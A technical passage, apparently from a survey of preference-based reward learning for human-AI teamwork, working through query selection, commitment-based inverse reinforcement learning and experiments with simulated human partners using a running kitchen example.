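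Suppose the agent in the kitchen should ask a question only if it expects to gain more than 0.2 bits of information. It should first ask the human to choose between cook + fetch and serve + clear, which has an expected gain of 0.41 bits. If the human picks serve + clear, the agent should stop, because the most informative next pair has an expected gain of only 0.12 bits. If the human picks cook + fetch, the agent should ask the same question again, because the expected gain is 0.32 bits.

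The designer still has to decide how many bits a second of the human's time is worth. It may be easier to measure both information and time in reward. At even odds, the pair earns 3 on average without a query. One noisy answer about cook + fetch and serve + clear raises this to 3.32, assuming the human knows what the agent will do and responds as well as possible. An answer about cook + clear and serve + clear also gives 0.41 bits, but raises the average only to 3.21. If asking reduces the reward by 0.3, only the first query is worth asking.

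People must also be able to answer the query. Bıyık and colleagues describe a robot learning how fast a person wants it to move, from 0 to 10 metres per second. Splitting the range in half leads it to ask whether 4.9 is better than 5.1, which nobody can judge by eye. They compared volume removal with information gain in two simulations, with 15 people, and on a real robot arm, with 12. Each participant answered 15 queries from each method in random order. People found the information-gain queries easier in all three tasks, and in the two simulations they also preferred the resulting behaviour.

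Letting people answer "about equal" can help too. In Bıyık and colleagues' model, this answer becomes more likely as the returns get closer. With their setting for how large a difference must be for people to notice it, the extra option raises the value of the best kitchen queries from 0.41 to 0.50 bits. It also reduced the number of wrong answers in their simulations.

Other kinds of question may sometimes work better than comparisons. *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* (Callaghan, 2023) describes INQUIRE, a system that chooses between asking for a demonstration, a correction, a comparison, or a simple verdict of good or bad. When all four were treated as equal effort for the teacher, it usually asked for one demonstration and then switched to comparisons. When it took differences in effort into account, it asked for more verdicts. The simulated teacher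 never made mistakes, which makes verdicts look more useful than they would be with real people, since a person who gives the wrong verdict teaches the robot the opposite of what they meant.

When the two clips differ in what the human does, the human may reject one only because it shows them doing something they would never do. If the human is willing to follow several policies, the agent can take the human's part in each clip from those. If the human is willing to follow only one, the agent has little need for pairs that vary the human's part until it gets a new partner.

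The examples should still include bad behaviour by the agent. Merker and colleagues showed participants simulated clips because arbitrary movements are unsafe on a real robot, and a safety filter would leave only acceptable ones. They cite 2026 research which found that reward models trained on such filtered data overrate behaviour that people reject.

### Batches and language

If the agent chooses each query after hearing the previous answer, the human may have to wait while it computes. The agent can instead prepare a batch of queries. In the kitchen, asking about cook + fetch and serve + clear twice in a row gives 0.64 bits of information in total, compared with 0.65 if the agent picks the second pair after hearing the first answer. The loss is small because the kitchen has few pairs to choose from. In a larger task, the ten pairs with the highest scores may all be versions of the same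 comparison, so a batch also needs variety. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise reduces the human's workload by updating infrequently, and it uses a statistical method to choose informative queries.

A human who says "I picked that one because I'm cooking tonight" separates the plan from the reward, which no number of choices between clips could do in the earlier example. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) collects written reasons along with people's choices, so that the reward model relies less on features that only happen to accompany the preferred behaviour. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) points out that richer feedback can demand more mental effort, and it keeps the plain comparison but changes the answer model.

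*MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2024) uses language both to start the learning and to choose queries. A language model turns the person's instructions into probable weights for concepts such as speed, safety and scenery, and comparisons then correct those weights. To choose a pair, the system ranks the candidates by uncertainty and checks the top ones in order until the language model predicts that the person can answer one, based on which earlier queries they found difficult.

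By their formula, if people can answer half of all pairs, the language model judges 80% of pairs correctly, and the list has ten entries, this check would let people answer about 80% of the queries they see. The formula assumes that pairs near the top of the list are no harder than others. This is doubtful because the ranking score is highest when each candidate objective predicts an even split, so it favours pairs where the choice is close. Mahmud and colleagues report faster learning and more answerable queries on a grid world and a route-planning task.

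*CRED* (2026) makes queries easier by designing the environment along with the behaviours. In the peg task, this could mean placing an obstacle so that a gentle approach and a quick one look clearly different. In tabletop and navigation tasks, people found its queries easier to answer and less mentally demanding. The method needs a lot of computing power because it searches for good behaviours within every environment it considers.

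### When a rule is worth its computation

*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a simulated study, suggests that the best rule for choosing queries depends on how many features the reward has. Random querying needed about 958 queries to bring errors in predicted preferences down to 10%, information gain needed 563, and a rule called Boundary Lookahead needed 413. But the advantage of information gain shrank as the number of features grew, and with the most features it needed more queries than random choice. Boundary Lookahead needed only about 50 queries when the test left out pairs with very similar rewards, so query counts from different studies are hard to compare.

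| Rule | What it requires | When it is worth using |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | almost no computation | answers are cheap, or the reward has many features |
| Ensemble disagreement | several reward networks | the reward is a neural network, and a trial shows an advantage over random pairs |
| Volume removal | a sample of plausible objectives | rarely, since information gain takes similar computation and gives easier queries |
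| Information gain | a sample of plausible objectives and a good answer model | the reward has few features and the human's time is scarce |
| Ellis and colleagues' rule | the same, plus comparisons between sampled objectives | many parameters do not affect behaviour, or the agent will change setting or partner |
| Designing surroundings and behaviours together | a search within a search | the agent can prepare its queries before work starts |

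Choosing one query at a time may also miss a better sequence. Bıyık and colleagues argued in 2019 that this approach comes close to the best sequence when queries are chosen by information gain, but Ellis, Bıyık and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no such guarantee is known. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) offers a guarantee on the number of answers for a different rule that avoids complex optimisation. It concerns reward models for language models, where people compare two written responses, neither of which shows their own behaviour.

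## Learning from what the human does as well as says

Preference queries take up the human's time, and the answers may reflect the human's plan instead of the team objective. The agent can also learn without asking, by watching what the human does in the task. A person who knows the objective will usually act to serve it, so each action is evidence about the objective. The strength of this evidence depends partly on the agent, because the human chooses actions based on what they expect the agent to do. For example, the same person may cook if they expect the agent to bring ingredients, but serve if they expect it to clear tables.

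### A test in the kitchen

Suppose the agent in the kitchen announces its action before the human chooses, and then sticks to it. This is a commitment. A human who responds as well as possible will do the following:

| Agent commits to | Response under A | Reward under A | Response under B | Reward under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fetch | cook | 3 | cook | 3 |
| clear | serve | 4 | cook | 1 |

If the agent commits to fetching, the human cooks under both objectives, so the agent learns nothing about which one is true. If it commits to clearing, the human's response reveals the true objective. Under B, however, the team earns only 1 from this test when it could have earned 3.

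Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how long the pair will work together. At even odds, clearing averages 2.5 and fetching 3, so the test loses 0.5 in the first round. Knowing the objective then gains 0.5 in each later round, so the test breaks even after two rounds and comes out ahead from the third. If the agent gives A a probability of only 10%, breaking even takes 18 rounds. If the probability is above two-thirds, clearing has the higher average anyway, so the agent loses nothing by testing.

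The agent can also commit to a mixture, clearing with probability q and fetching otherwise. Cooking then earns 3 − 2q on average under both objectives, while serving earns 4q under A and 4q − 4 under B. A human with objective A serves if q is above 0.5, and a human with objective B always cooks. With q = 0.6, the test still separates A from B. Compared with always clearing, it earns 1.8 instead of 1 under B, but 2.4 instead of 4 under A, so it earns more on average if the probability of A is below one-third. It is less reliable with a human who makes mistakes, because under A serving beats cooking by 0.6 instead of 3.

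### Committing to a policy and watching the response

Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, study this kind of learning in tasks with many steps. In their model, the reward depends only on the state, and both partners know the transition probabilities. Each episode has three stages:

1. The agent commits to a policy πᴿ.
2. The human sees πᴿ and responds with a policy πᴴ.
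3. The pair carries out both policies. The agent then sees either the whole of πᴴ (full information) or only the states and actions that occurred (partial information).

This order of moves makes the interaction a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits and a follower responds. Once the agent has committed, its behaviour is part of the human's environment. For example, an agent that controls the doors of a maze chooses the layout, and the human plans a route through it. By changing its commitments, the agent can observe the same person pursuing the same objective in many mazes, whereas ordinary inverse reinforcement learning uses only one.

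The agent then has to work out which reward functions would make the response optimal. Let P be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under πᴿ and πᴴ, and let r list the rewards of the states. The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so V = r + γPV. Solving for V gives

V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r

where I is the identity matrix. The response is optimal if the human could not do better in any state by switching to another action b for one step. The reward of the current state is the same either way, so only the value of the next state matters:

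(P − P_b)(I − γP)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every human action b

P_b contains the transition probabilities when the human takes action b in every state. A reward function that meets these conditions is feasible. In a task with 392 states and four human actions, a response that names one action per state gives 3 × 392 = 1,176 inequalities. Each further episode adds another set of inequalities. All of them are linear in r, so a computer can handle them efficiently.

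In the kitchen, if each outcome counts as a final state, each human response gives one inequality. If the agent commits to clearing and the human serves, serve + clear must be worth at least as much as cook + clear. Objective A meets this condition (4 ≥ 1), but B does not (0 < 1).

Some ambiguity always remains, because if r is feasible, so is λ₁r + λ₂ for any λ₁ ≥ 0 and any λ₂. No response can rule out a constant reward (λ₁ = 0), since it makes any behaviour optimal. Unlike in Knox and colleagues' example, adding a constant here doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, because it adds λ₂/(1 − γ) to the value of every state, whatever the partners do.

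### How one response could identify the reward

Kleine Büning and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that the human's response to a single well-chosen commitment by the agent can identify the true reward function up to scale and a constant. The result assumes that the human responds optimally and that the agent can induce any transition probabilities.

A task with three states, worth 0, 1 and 2, shows how the proof works. The human has two actions. One leads to each state with probability 1/3. The agent arranges for the other action to have different odds depending on where the human is:

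| Current state | Odds of reaching states 1, 2 and 3 by the other action | What the human's preference for the even odds implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 | r₂ is at most halfway between r₁ and r₃ |
| 2 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | r₂ is at least halfway between r₁ and r₃ |
| 3 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | r₃ is at least r₁ |

If the human chooses the even odds in all three states, r₂ must be exactly halfway between r₁ and r₃, and r₃ cannot be below r₁. This fixes the reward up to scale and a constant.

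To set up these odds, though, the agent had to know that r₂ was halfway. The general proof builds the commitment from the true reward, so it shows that an ideal test exists but not how to find it. In one episode, the agent can instead check a guess by making the commitment that would be ideal if the guess were right. The result also depends on how the human breaks ties, because they are indifferent between the two actions in states 1 and 2. In the general construction, they are indifferent in every state but one. A real person with a slight bias towards one action could easily mislead the agent.

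The other premises are also demanding. To be optimal, the human must replan the whole task for each new commitment and never make a mistake. Both partners must know how likely every next state is, which in the peg task would include what happens when the peg touches the plate. The agent must also be able to show the human its policy. That is easy if the policy is a maze layout, but few people could read the policy of a neural network that moves an arm. Kleine Büning and colleagues leave the case where the human sees only the agent's actions for future work. With full information, the agent also needs to know what the human would do in states the pair may rarely visit. They suggest that long episodes or repeated commitments could provide this information.

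Control over the transitions is the hardest premise to meet. In the kitchen, no commitment lets the human choose between cook + fetch and cook + clear, because the agent decides whether to fetch or clear. In the peg task, the plate arm can block a path or leave it open, but it cannot freely choose where a movement of the human's arm leads. Kleine Büning and colleagues call the assumption very strong and add that milder assumptions may be enough for the agent to be an optimal partner.

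### Learning while working together

Their algorithm for an optimal human needs no ideal test. In each episode, the agent does the following:

1. It commits to a policy, observes the whole response and adds the new inequalities to the earlier ones.
2. It draws a random weight for each state and uses linear programming to find the feasible reward function with the largest weighted sum. Rewards cannot be negative and must add up to 1, which excludes nothing important because every reward function has an equivalent of this form. If the result is constant, the agent draws new weights.
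3. It computes the best joint plan for this reward function and commits to its own half in the next episode.

The agent never deliberately sacrifices reward to learn. It acts on a guess by committing to its half of the best joint plan. This is the right choice if the guess is correct, because an optimal human will then supply the other half or something equally good. The human's response may also show that the guess is wrong.

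Kleine Büning and colleagues measure regret, the difference between the reward the best commitment would have earned and the reward the pair earned. They prove that average regret falls to zero under one further condition. Whenever a wrong reward function leads to a worse joint plan, the human must have a best response to the agent's half that would be a mistake under that wrong function. The human must also break ties at random, so that this response eventually occurs. They do not prove how fast regret falls.

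The kitchen example does not meet the condition. If the human has objective A and the agent guesses B, the agent fetches and the human cooks, which is the right response under both objectives. The human's response therefore doesn't rule out B, even though the pair earns 3 instead of 4. The random weights can help. If A and B are the only candidates and the agent picks between them at even odds each episode, it will take two episodes on average to try A, and the human's response will then rule out B.

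The agent may never correct other wrong guesses. Suppose the human has objective B, but the agent believes that cook + clear is worth 5. The agent clears, and the human cooks, as the agent expects. The human never chooses between fetching and clearing, so no response can show the agent that it is wrong, and the pair earns 1 instead of 3 whenever the agent acts on this belief.

### When the human makes mistakes

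Kleine Büning and colleagues model imperfect humans with the same exponential rule as Zhao and colleagues. The human takes action b in state s with probability proportional to exp(β × Q\*(s, b)), where Q\* now takes the agent's commitment as given. The agent sees only what happened in each episode and doesn't know β. To judge how well each combination of a reward function and a β fits, it multiplies the probabilities that the combination gives to the observed actions. It uses random sampling to estimate the average reward function and the average β, then looks for the best commitment for those averages.

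In the kitchen with β = 1, if the human knows that the agent will clear, the human serves with probability 0.95 under A and 0.27 under B. The human would choose serve + clear over cook + clear in a preference query with the same probabilities, so watching what the human does provides the same 0.41 bits of information as the answer to the query.

Mistakes also complicate the choice of commitment. Suppose the human can either finish at once for a reward of 3 or hand over to the agent, which can then earn 1 or 0. After a handover, the agent should take the 1. But with β = 1, a human who expects this hands over 12% of the time, and the pair averages 2.76. If the agent commits to taking 0, the human hands over only 5% of the time, and the average rises to 2.86. The best commitment at the start is therefore not the best one after a handover, so standard planning methods can fail, because they rely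 on a policy that is best from every state. Kleine Büning and colleagues provide an approximate method. In their simulations, it did better than committing to the agent's half of the best joint plan, and its advantage was larger when the human made more mistakes.

The experiments used two kinds of simulated task. In the first, a maze, the partners move a cart on a 7 by 7 grid. At every step, the agent unlocks two of the four doors around the cart and the human tries to move it through one. The maze contains three rewards, worth 1, 2 and 3, which disappear once collected. Only the human knows where they are. The 49 positions and eight combinations of remaining rewards make 392 states. The other tasks have 200 states, four actions for each partner, and random transitions and rewards.

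The baseline agent saw the human respond only to its first, randomly chosen policy. With optimal responses and full information, the interactive agent had much lower regret than the baseline after a few episodes, averaged over 5 runs. With imperfect responses and partial information, averaged over 10 runs, both agents improved as they collected more data, but the interactive agent, which varied its policy, learned much more per episode. These gains did not require full control over the transitions, since the agent in the maze could only open and close doors. However, the simulated human followed the assumed response model exactly and always knew the agent's policy.

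### What observed policies leave open

Observed policies can leave more ambiguity than noisy comparisons, even if the agent sees the human's policy perfectly. The results of Skalse and colleagues apply to an observer in one fixed environment, and the reward may depend on the state, the action and the next state. By their Theorem 3.2, knowing every optimal policy leaves open any reward function R for which some set of state values Ψ satisfies

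E[R(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for the best actions and only for those. The average is over the possible next states s′. In other words, the best actions have to remain best, but the others can be worse by any amount. Someone who only ever sees the best joint plan under A, serve + clear, cannot tell whether cook + fetch is worth 3.9 or −100.

As with answers to queries, an imperfect human reveals more than a perfect one. By Theorem 3.3, a policy that follows the exponential rule with a known β determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution. Redistribution changes the rewards for different next states but keeps their average the same. Suppose a quick approach with the plate ends cleanly 90% of the time and with a bump 10% of the time. The average reward is 7 whether a clean finish is worth 10 and a bump −20, or a clean finish is worth 8 and a bump −2, so the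 human would approach quickly just as often in either case.

This can cause trouble in a new environment. If a worn gripper makes half of all quick approaches end in a bump, the average is −5 with the first pair of rewards and 3 with the second. Rewards of −16.25 for a clean finish and 216.25 for a bump would also average 7 before the change, but 100 afterwards. More generally, Theorem 4.2 shows that wherever the transition probabilities differ between the old and new environments, a reward function that fits the old data perfectly can have any average reward in the new one.

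The theorem requires rewards that depend on the next state and data, such as policies, that reflect only the average over next states. It does not directly apply to noisy comparisons of clips, because a clip shows whether the plate bumped, which lets the human judge a bump separately from a clean finish. Redistribution also does not arise in Kleine Büning and colleagues' model, because the reward there depends only on the current state.

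A related gap does appear in teams if the reward depends on both partners' actions. If the agent commits to fetching half the time and clearing the other half, cooking is worth 2 on average under B. Swapping the rewards for cook + fetch and cook + clear would not change that average or the human's behaviour, but it would change the agent's best response to cooking from fetching to clearing.

### Relaxing the premises

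More recent work drops some of these assumptions, though each time with a drawback. *Learning to Collaborate with Unknown Agents in the Absence of Reward*, a 2025 conference paper by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, doesn't require a visible commitment and lets the partner's objective change over time. Its method, STUN, compares the actions of partners whose reward is unknown with examples from simulated agents whose rewards are known. It assigns a higher probability to a candidate reward if simulated agents with similar rewards acted like the partner. During training, STUN also learns policies for many possible rewards, so once it has estimated the partner's reward, it can switch to a suitable policy without further training.

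In the paper's tests on one map of the combat game StarCraft, partners differed in how much they valued keeping their side alive or damaging the enemy. STUN's average reward over 11 types of partner was 2.31. Agents with one fixed style averaged at most 2.07, and agents that trained on many rewards but did not infer the partner's averaged at most 1.80. In a pursuit game where partners changed their objective every 20 rounds, STUN adapted within 5 to 10 rounds. All the partners were simulated. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is optimal if the reward estimates are right on average, but the supporting result holds only with unlimited examples and observations. The method also needs example agents that resemble the real partner, which are hard to provide if the partner is a person with unusual habits.

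Humans may still be learning what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the human acts well from the start. One of its models assumes only that the human's average loss per step shrinks to zero. An observer can then learn the preferred action, for instance by copying the human's latest choice, but it generally learns nothing about how the other actions compare. For example, someone who always serves may prefer serving or be indifferent between the two jobs.

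In their other model, the human chooses by the exponential rule using their own estimates of the rewards, which become accurate over time. The observer can then estimate differences in reward from how often the human takes each action. Suppose the agent always clears, and a human with objective A serves half the time in the first 20 rounds and 95% of the time after that. After 100 rounds, the human has served 86 times, and the estimated advantage of serving, ln(86/14) with β = 1, is 1.8. After 1,000 rounds, it is 2.8, close to the true value of 3. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error shrinks in this way, although their bound is weaker for actions that the human rarely takes. Their observer has to know β and does not act in the task, whereas a working partner would also be changing the situation while the human learns.

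Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, keep the visible commitment but do not require optimal responses or near-total control. Their follower obeys the exponential rule, and the game lasts one step. They prove that, in some games, observing any number of responses to a single commitment cannot guarantee a good policy for the leader. In the kitchen, for example, the human has two actions, so response frequencies under one commitment reveal only one number, the average advantage of cooking over serving. An agent that always fetches can measure this advantage for fetching but not for clearing.

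Their algorithm instead chooses the commitment whose response should reduce uncertainty the most, given what it has already learned. If the follower's reward is described by d numbers, the leader's expected loss after K responses is roughly proportional to √(d/K), so halving the loss takes about four times as many responses. No method can do much better in the hardest games. The guarantee requires preliminary exploration, which can take exponentially longer as the rewards grow and the follower becomes more consistent. In a simulation of rangers and poachers with 50 random seeds, the algorithm approximately matched or beat every alternative, including one that chose commitments at random.

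In Bergerault and colleagues' game, however, the two players have separate rewards, and the leader already knows its own. An agent in a team has to learn the reward it shares with the human, and it cannot learn everything it needs to know about its own actions from the human's responses.

### When answers fill the gaps that actions leave

Preference queries can supply information that the human's actions do not. In the kitchen, the human responds to an action the agent has already committed to, so the response shows only whether the human prefers cooking or serving given that action. When a query shows the same human action in both clips, the human compares fetching with clearing. Such queries cannot distinguish A from B, but the human's actions can. Those actions cannot distinguish A from C, which ranks the outcomes in the same order as A but with different gaps between them. C differs from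 A only in subtracting 0.9 from the value of both outcomes in which the agent clears, which never changes the human's choice between cooking and serving.

| What the agent observes | Can it tell A from B? | Can it tell A from C? |
|---|---|---|
| responses to both commitments | yes | no |
| noisy answers about clips with the same human action | no | yes |
| both | yes | yes |

If the human's actions and answers both follow the exponential rule with a known β, together they determine all four rewards up to a constant. The actions show how cook + fetch compares with serve + fetch, and how cook + clear compares with serve + clear. An answer comparing cook + fetch with cook + clear links these two pairs. The remaining comparison, between serve + fetch and serve + clear, provides a check. If the four differences do not add up to zero around the loop, the model of the human is wrong. For instance,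 the human may be more careful when acting than when judging clips.

When either a query or a commitment could settle the question, the agent can compare how much reward the pair would lose with each. Suppose the human never errs and is willing to change jobs. If the agent considers A and B equally likely, the pair averages 3.5 in that round when the agent asks first and 2.5 when it tests by clearing, so asking is better unless getting an answer reduces the reward by more than 1. If the agent is already 90% sure of A, the difference is only 0.2.

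None of this helps much if the human will follow only one policy. A human with objective A who insists on cooking will cook even if the agent commits to clearing. The agent will then wrongly conclude that the objective is B, as it would from answers that reflect the human's plan.

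## Training the agent when the human's part is unknown or changes

Even with an estimate of the team objective, the agent has to learn how to act by practising the task many times, and the result of each attempt depends on what the human does at the same moment. Few people would repeat a task for a million steps, so for much of training the human's actions have to come from another source. Bhambri and colleagues measured the effect of generating these actions at random, and of the human switching between several ways of working.

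### The training loop

Their method adapts the algorithm that Lee, Smith and Abbeel introduced in *PEBBLE* (2021) for agents that act alone. It has six steps:

1. **Explore.** Before the first query, the agent earns a bonus for reaching states unlike those it has already seen. The bonus grows with the distance between the current state and similar states in its store of past experience. Without this step, the first clips would show random twitching, which people find hard to compare. Exploration lasts 1,000 steps in the highway tasks and 5,000 in the locomotion tasks.
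2. **Pick the human's policy.** At the start of each episode, the program draws one of the policies the human is willing to follow, and the human keeps to it until the episode ends.
3. **Ask.** At regular intervals, the agent draws pairs of clips from its store and asks which is better. It asks 25 queries every 500 steps on the highway and 14 queries every 10,000 steps in the locomotion tasks.
4. **Fit the reward.** The agent trains three reward networks on all the answers so far, using the Bradley-Terry model and the cross-entropy loss. Each network's output for a single step lies between −1 and 1.
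5. **Relabel.** The agent uses the updated networks to recompute the reward of every step in its store.
6. **Act and learn.** While access to the human's policy lasts, the human's action comes from that policy. After that, the program draws it at random. The agent stores the state, both actions, the next state and the predicted reward, then improves its policy using samples from the store.

Steps 2 to 6 repeat until training ends. In the last step, the agent uses soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that trains one network to predict an action's return and another to choose actions with high predicted returns. SAC can learn from old experience, so the agent needs less practice, but the old rewards go out of date whenever the reward networks change. Relabelling corrects them. In tests on a simulated four-legged robot, Lee and colleagues found that relabelling improved performance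 significantly and that the exploration phase improved it further.

Bhambri and colleagues changed only the human's part in this loop, adding the choice of a human policy and the switch to random actions. Relabelling corrects the reward of a stored step, but the step still contains the partner's random action, so the agent learns to work with a partner who acts at random, however accurate the reward becomes.

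They made the same changes to two later algorithms built on PEBBLE. The first, RUNE, comes from Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. It adds a bonus for trying things on which the reward networks disagree:

training reward = average prediction + w × standard deviation of the predictions

The weight w shrinks during training, so the agent explores early and later concentrates on the estimated reward. In a team, the agent controls only its own part of the exploration. If the networks in the kitchen give different reward estimates for serving, the agent cannot test those estimates by itself, because the human decides whether to serve.

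The second, *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022), gets more training data out of each answer. When the reward network predicts with very high confidence which of two clips the human would prefer, SURF adds that prediction to the training data as if the human had given it. It also randomly trims clips slightly and keeps the original answer, assuming that such a small change would not alter the human's preference.

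Bhambri and colleagues set the threshold for certainty at 0.95. In the kitchen, a network that had learned objective A exactly would predict with probability 0.98 that the human prefers serve + clear to serve + fetch, so SURF would label that pair itself. It would still leave the choice between the two plans, cook + fetch and serve + clear, to the human, because the probability there is only 0.73. If a prediction is above the threshold but wrong, SURF reinforces the mistake.

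### Eight tasks and a simulated human

In the three highway tasks, the human and the agent each drive a car. The agent starts behind the human and has to overtake without a collision and merge back into the human's lane. The human also cares about the route. In one task, both cars start in the left-hand lane of three, and the human wants the agent to pass in the far right lane instead of the middle one. At each step of this task, the pair receives a reward of 1 if the agent is ahead of the human in the same lane and −0.5 if it is behind the human in that lane. The reward is 0.25 if the agent is in the far right lane and −1 if it drives close to the human's car in the middle lane.

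The other five tasks use simulated robots that have to move forwards, with the joints of a single body divided between the partners:

| Robot | Human controls | Agent controls |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | right leg | left leg |
| Hopper | thigh | lower leg and foot |
| Cheetah | front joints | back joints |
| Ant | front left and back right legs | the other two legs |
| Swimmer | first joint | second joint |

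Neither partner can do much alone here. If the cheetah's front joints move at random, no movement of the back joints will make it run well.

Bhambri and colleagues used a simulated human instead of real participants. To create it, they trained a single controller for both partners with the true reward, then used the human's half of the controller's actions as the human's policy. A script answered the queries. It always chose the clip with the higher total reward and broke ties at random. The agent could ask up to 800 queries in the highway tasks and up to 1,400 in the locomotion tasks. The researchers ran each setting three times.

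For a real person, acting would be a much greater burden than answering queries. On Cheetah, 10% access covers the first 100,000 steps, so training takes about a million. At ten actions a second, they would take about 28 hours. Answering 1,400 queries at three to five seconds each would take between one and two hours.

### How access and flexibility affected the returns

The paper presents its results as learning curves, without a table of final returns, so they show the direction of each effect better than its size:

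| Condition | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| one human policy, full access (Specified Orchestration) | all eight | all three algorithms reached returns that Bhambri and colleagues call optimal |
| one human policy, no access | the highway tasks and Cheetah | returns were much lower |
| one human policy, 50% access on the highway and 10% in Cheetah | the same four | returns fell sharply as soon as access ended |
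| three human policies, full access | the same four | returns were lower than with one policy, especially in Cheetah |

The success with full access is expected, because Specified Orchestration is the kind of single-agent problem PEBBLE was designed for. Lee and colleagues had already shown that, on three locomotion tasks, 1,400 scripted answers were enough for PEBBLE to match an agent that had access to the true reward. The new result shows that PEBBLE still works when the agent controls only half of a body and a competent partner controls the rest.

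RUNE consistently outperformed the other two algorithms on the locomotion tasks, but three runs are weak evidence for this ranking. The drops in performance in the other conditions are more convincing because they occurred with all three algorithms in all four tasks. However, these results only cover methods from 2021 and 2022, none of which includes a model of the partner.

Bhambri and colleagues were surprised that a more flexible human made the agent do worse. This flexibility doesn't help the agent because their simulated human draws one of its three policies at random, whatever the agent does, and the agent has to be compatible with all of them. They mention a less demanding alternative in which the agent has to be compatible with only one. Flexibility would help if the human adapted to the agent rather than choosing at random.

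### Is the reward wrong, or the policy?

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that limited access to the human's policy and multiple human policies damage reward learning. Their evidence is a lower return, but the return would also fall if the agent learned the reward correctly and then learned the wrong policy from it.

In the kitchen, for example, suppose the agent knows objective A exactly but practises with a partner who cooks or serves with equal probability. Clearing then earns 2.5 on average and fetching earns 1.5, so the agent learns to clear. If it later works with a human who always cooks, the pair earns 1 instead of the 3 it would earn if the agent fetched, even though the agent has the right objective. With a human who always serves, the pair would earn 4 and the agent's policy would look optimal.

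A similar loss occurs when the real human alternates. If the human cooks half the time and serves the other half, and the agent cannot tell in advance which it will be, the pair earns at most 2.5 on average under A. If the human told the agent the plan each time, the pair would earn 3 when the human cooks and 4 when the human serves, an average of 3.5. The pair loses that one point because the agent does not know the plan, and no number of preference queries about the reward would recover it.

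The timing of the fall under partial access also needs explaining. Suppose a human with objective A always cooks, and the agent keeps all its experience. If cooking makes up a share p of the stored steps, fetching earns 3p on average and clearing earns 4 − 3p, so the agent fetches as long as p is above two-thirds. Half of all random actions are cooking, so p stays above two-thirds while more than a third of the stored steps contain the human's real actions. With 50% access, that share never drops below a half, and the agent keeps fetching to the end. With 10% access, it drops to a third only when training is 30% complete. In both cases, the stored experience should keep the agent fetching for some time after the human leaves.

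An immediate fall is easier to explain if the returns come from the training episodes, where random actions have just replaced the human's. The return would then drop at once even if the agent were perfect. The published pseudocode contains no separate test with the real human. However, the kitchen is much simpler than the cheetah, and random movements of the cheetah's front joints could quickly put it into positions the agent has never experienced, where the agent's policy might fail.

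Reward learning may well have suffered too. When half of the cheetah moves at random, most clips show it floundering, and comparisons between failures give the networks little information about good running. Only about 140 of the 1,400 queries would come before the human's actions run out. In the condition with three human policies, the script's perfect answers could be another obstacle, because they may not reveal how much the returns differ, and the agent needs that information to compromise between policies.

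Random actions can also make reward learning easier. A random partner serves half the time, so the clips show all four kitchen outcomes, including the two that a mask covers when the human always cooks. In this respect, the agent with no access gets better data about the reward than the agent with full access, though it learns a worse policy for the human it will work with.

The script also makes the no-access condition easier, because it compares clips only by task reward and not by how well they match the human's own plan. A real driver might reject a clip in which their own car swerved at random, whatever the agent's car did. The experiments leave out this source of error, so random actions could harm reward learning more with people than they did here.

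### What the reward network can see

It is also unclear whether the reward networks receive the human's action. Bhambri and colleagues describe the input as a state and an action without specifying whose action it is. Their pseudocode adds the human's action to each stored step, but writes the predicted reward as a function of the state alone. This doesn't show that the networks ignore actions, because the original PEBBLE paper uses the same notation in its pseudocode but includes both states and actions in its formulas. Bhambri and colleagues also report that they did not need to change the design of the reward network, which is consistent with either possibility. The code they submitted with the paper should show whether the human's action is included.

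In the kitchen, it would make a large difference. Suppose the network sees only the agent's action, and the clips show a human who acts at random. If one clip shows fetching and the other clearing, there are four equally likely combinations:

| Clip with fetching | Clip with clearing | Preferred under A |
|---|---|---|
| cook + fetch, 3 | cook + clear, 1 | fetching |
| cook + fetch, 3 | serve + clear, 4 | clearing |
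| serve + fetch, 0 | cook + clear, 1 | clearing |
| serve + fetch, 0 | serve + clear, 4 | clearing |

Clearing wins three out of four comparisons, so the network scores clearing ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than fetching. It will still do so when the agent works with a human who always cooks. A network that takes both the human's and the agent's actions as input can learn, from the same answers, that fetching is better when the human cooks.

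In the highway tasks, the reward depends on the positions of the two cars, which are part of the state, so a network could predict it without the human's steering as an input. If returns fall in these tasks when access ends, the missing input is unlikely to be the main reason. In the locomotion tasks, the state includes the position and speed of every joint, but the standard rewards for these robots also have a small penalty for effort, which depends on both partners' actions.

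### A test that separates the two errors

One experiment could show how much of the loss comes from each source. It would train four agents, using either the true or the learned reward and either the human's real actions or random ones, and then test all four with the real human. For a human with objective A who always cooks, the kitchen gives these results if the learned reward is accurate:

| Reward during training | Trained with the human's real actions | Trained with random actions |
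|---|---|---|
| true | 3 | 1 |
| learned | 3 | 1 |

Bhambri and colleagues compared the two agents in the bottom row. The top row is easy to add because an agent that sees the true reward needs no queries. If random actions lower the return as much in the top row as in the bottom, the drop is not evidence that reward learning failed. If they lower it much more in the bottom row, the learned reward is probably contributing to the drop.

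The choice of partner also affects which clips the human judges, so the bottom right agent could have both a worse reward and a worse policy. To separate these two causes, researchers could freeze the reward network that was trained with random actions, then use it to train a new agent with the human's real actions. If the new agent does well, the reward was good enough and the old policy was the problem. If it does badly, the reward is the problem, at least for this partner.

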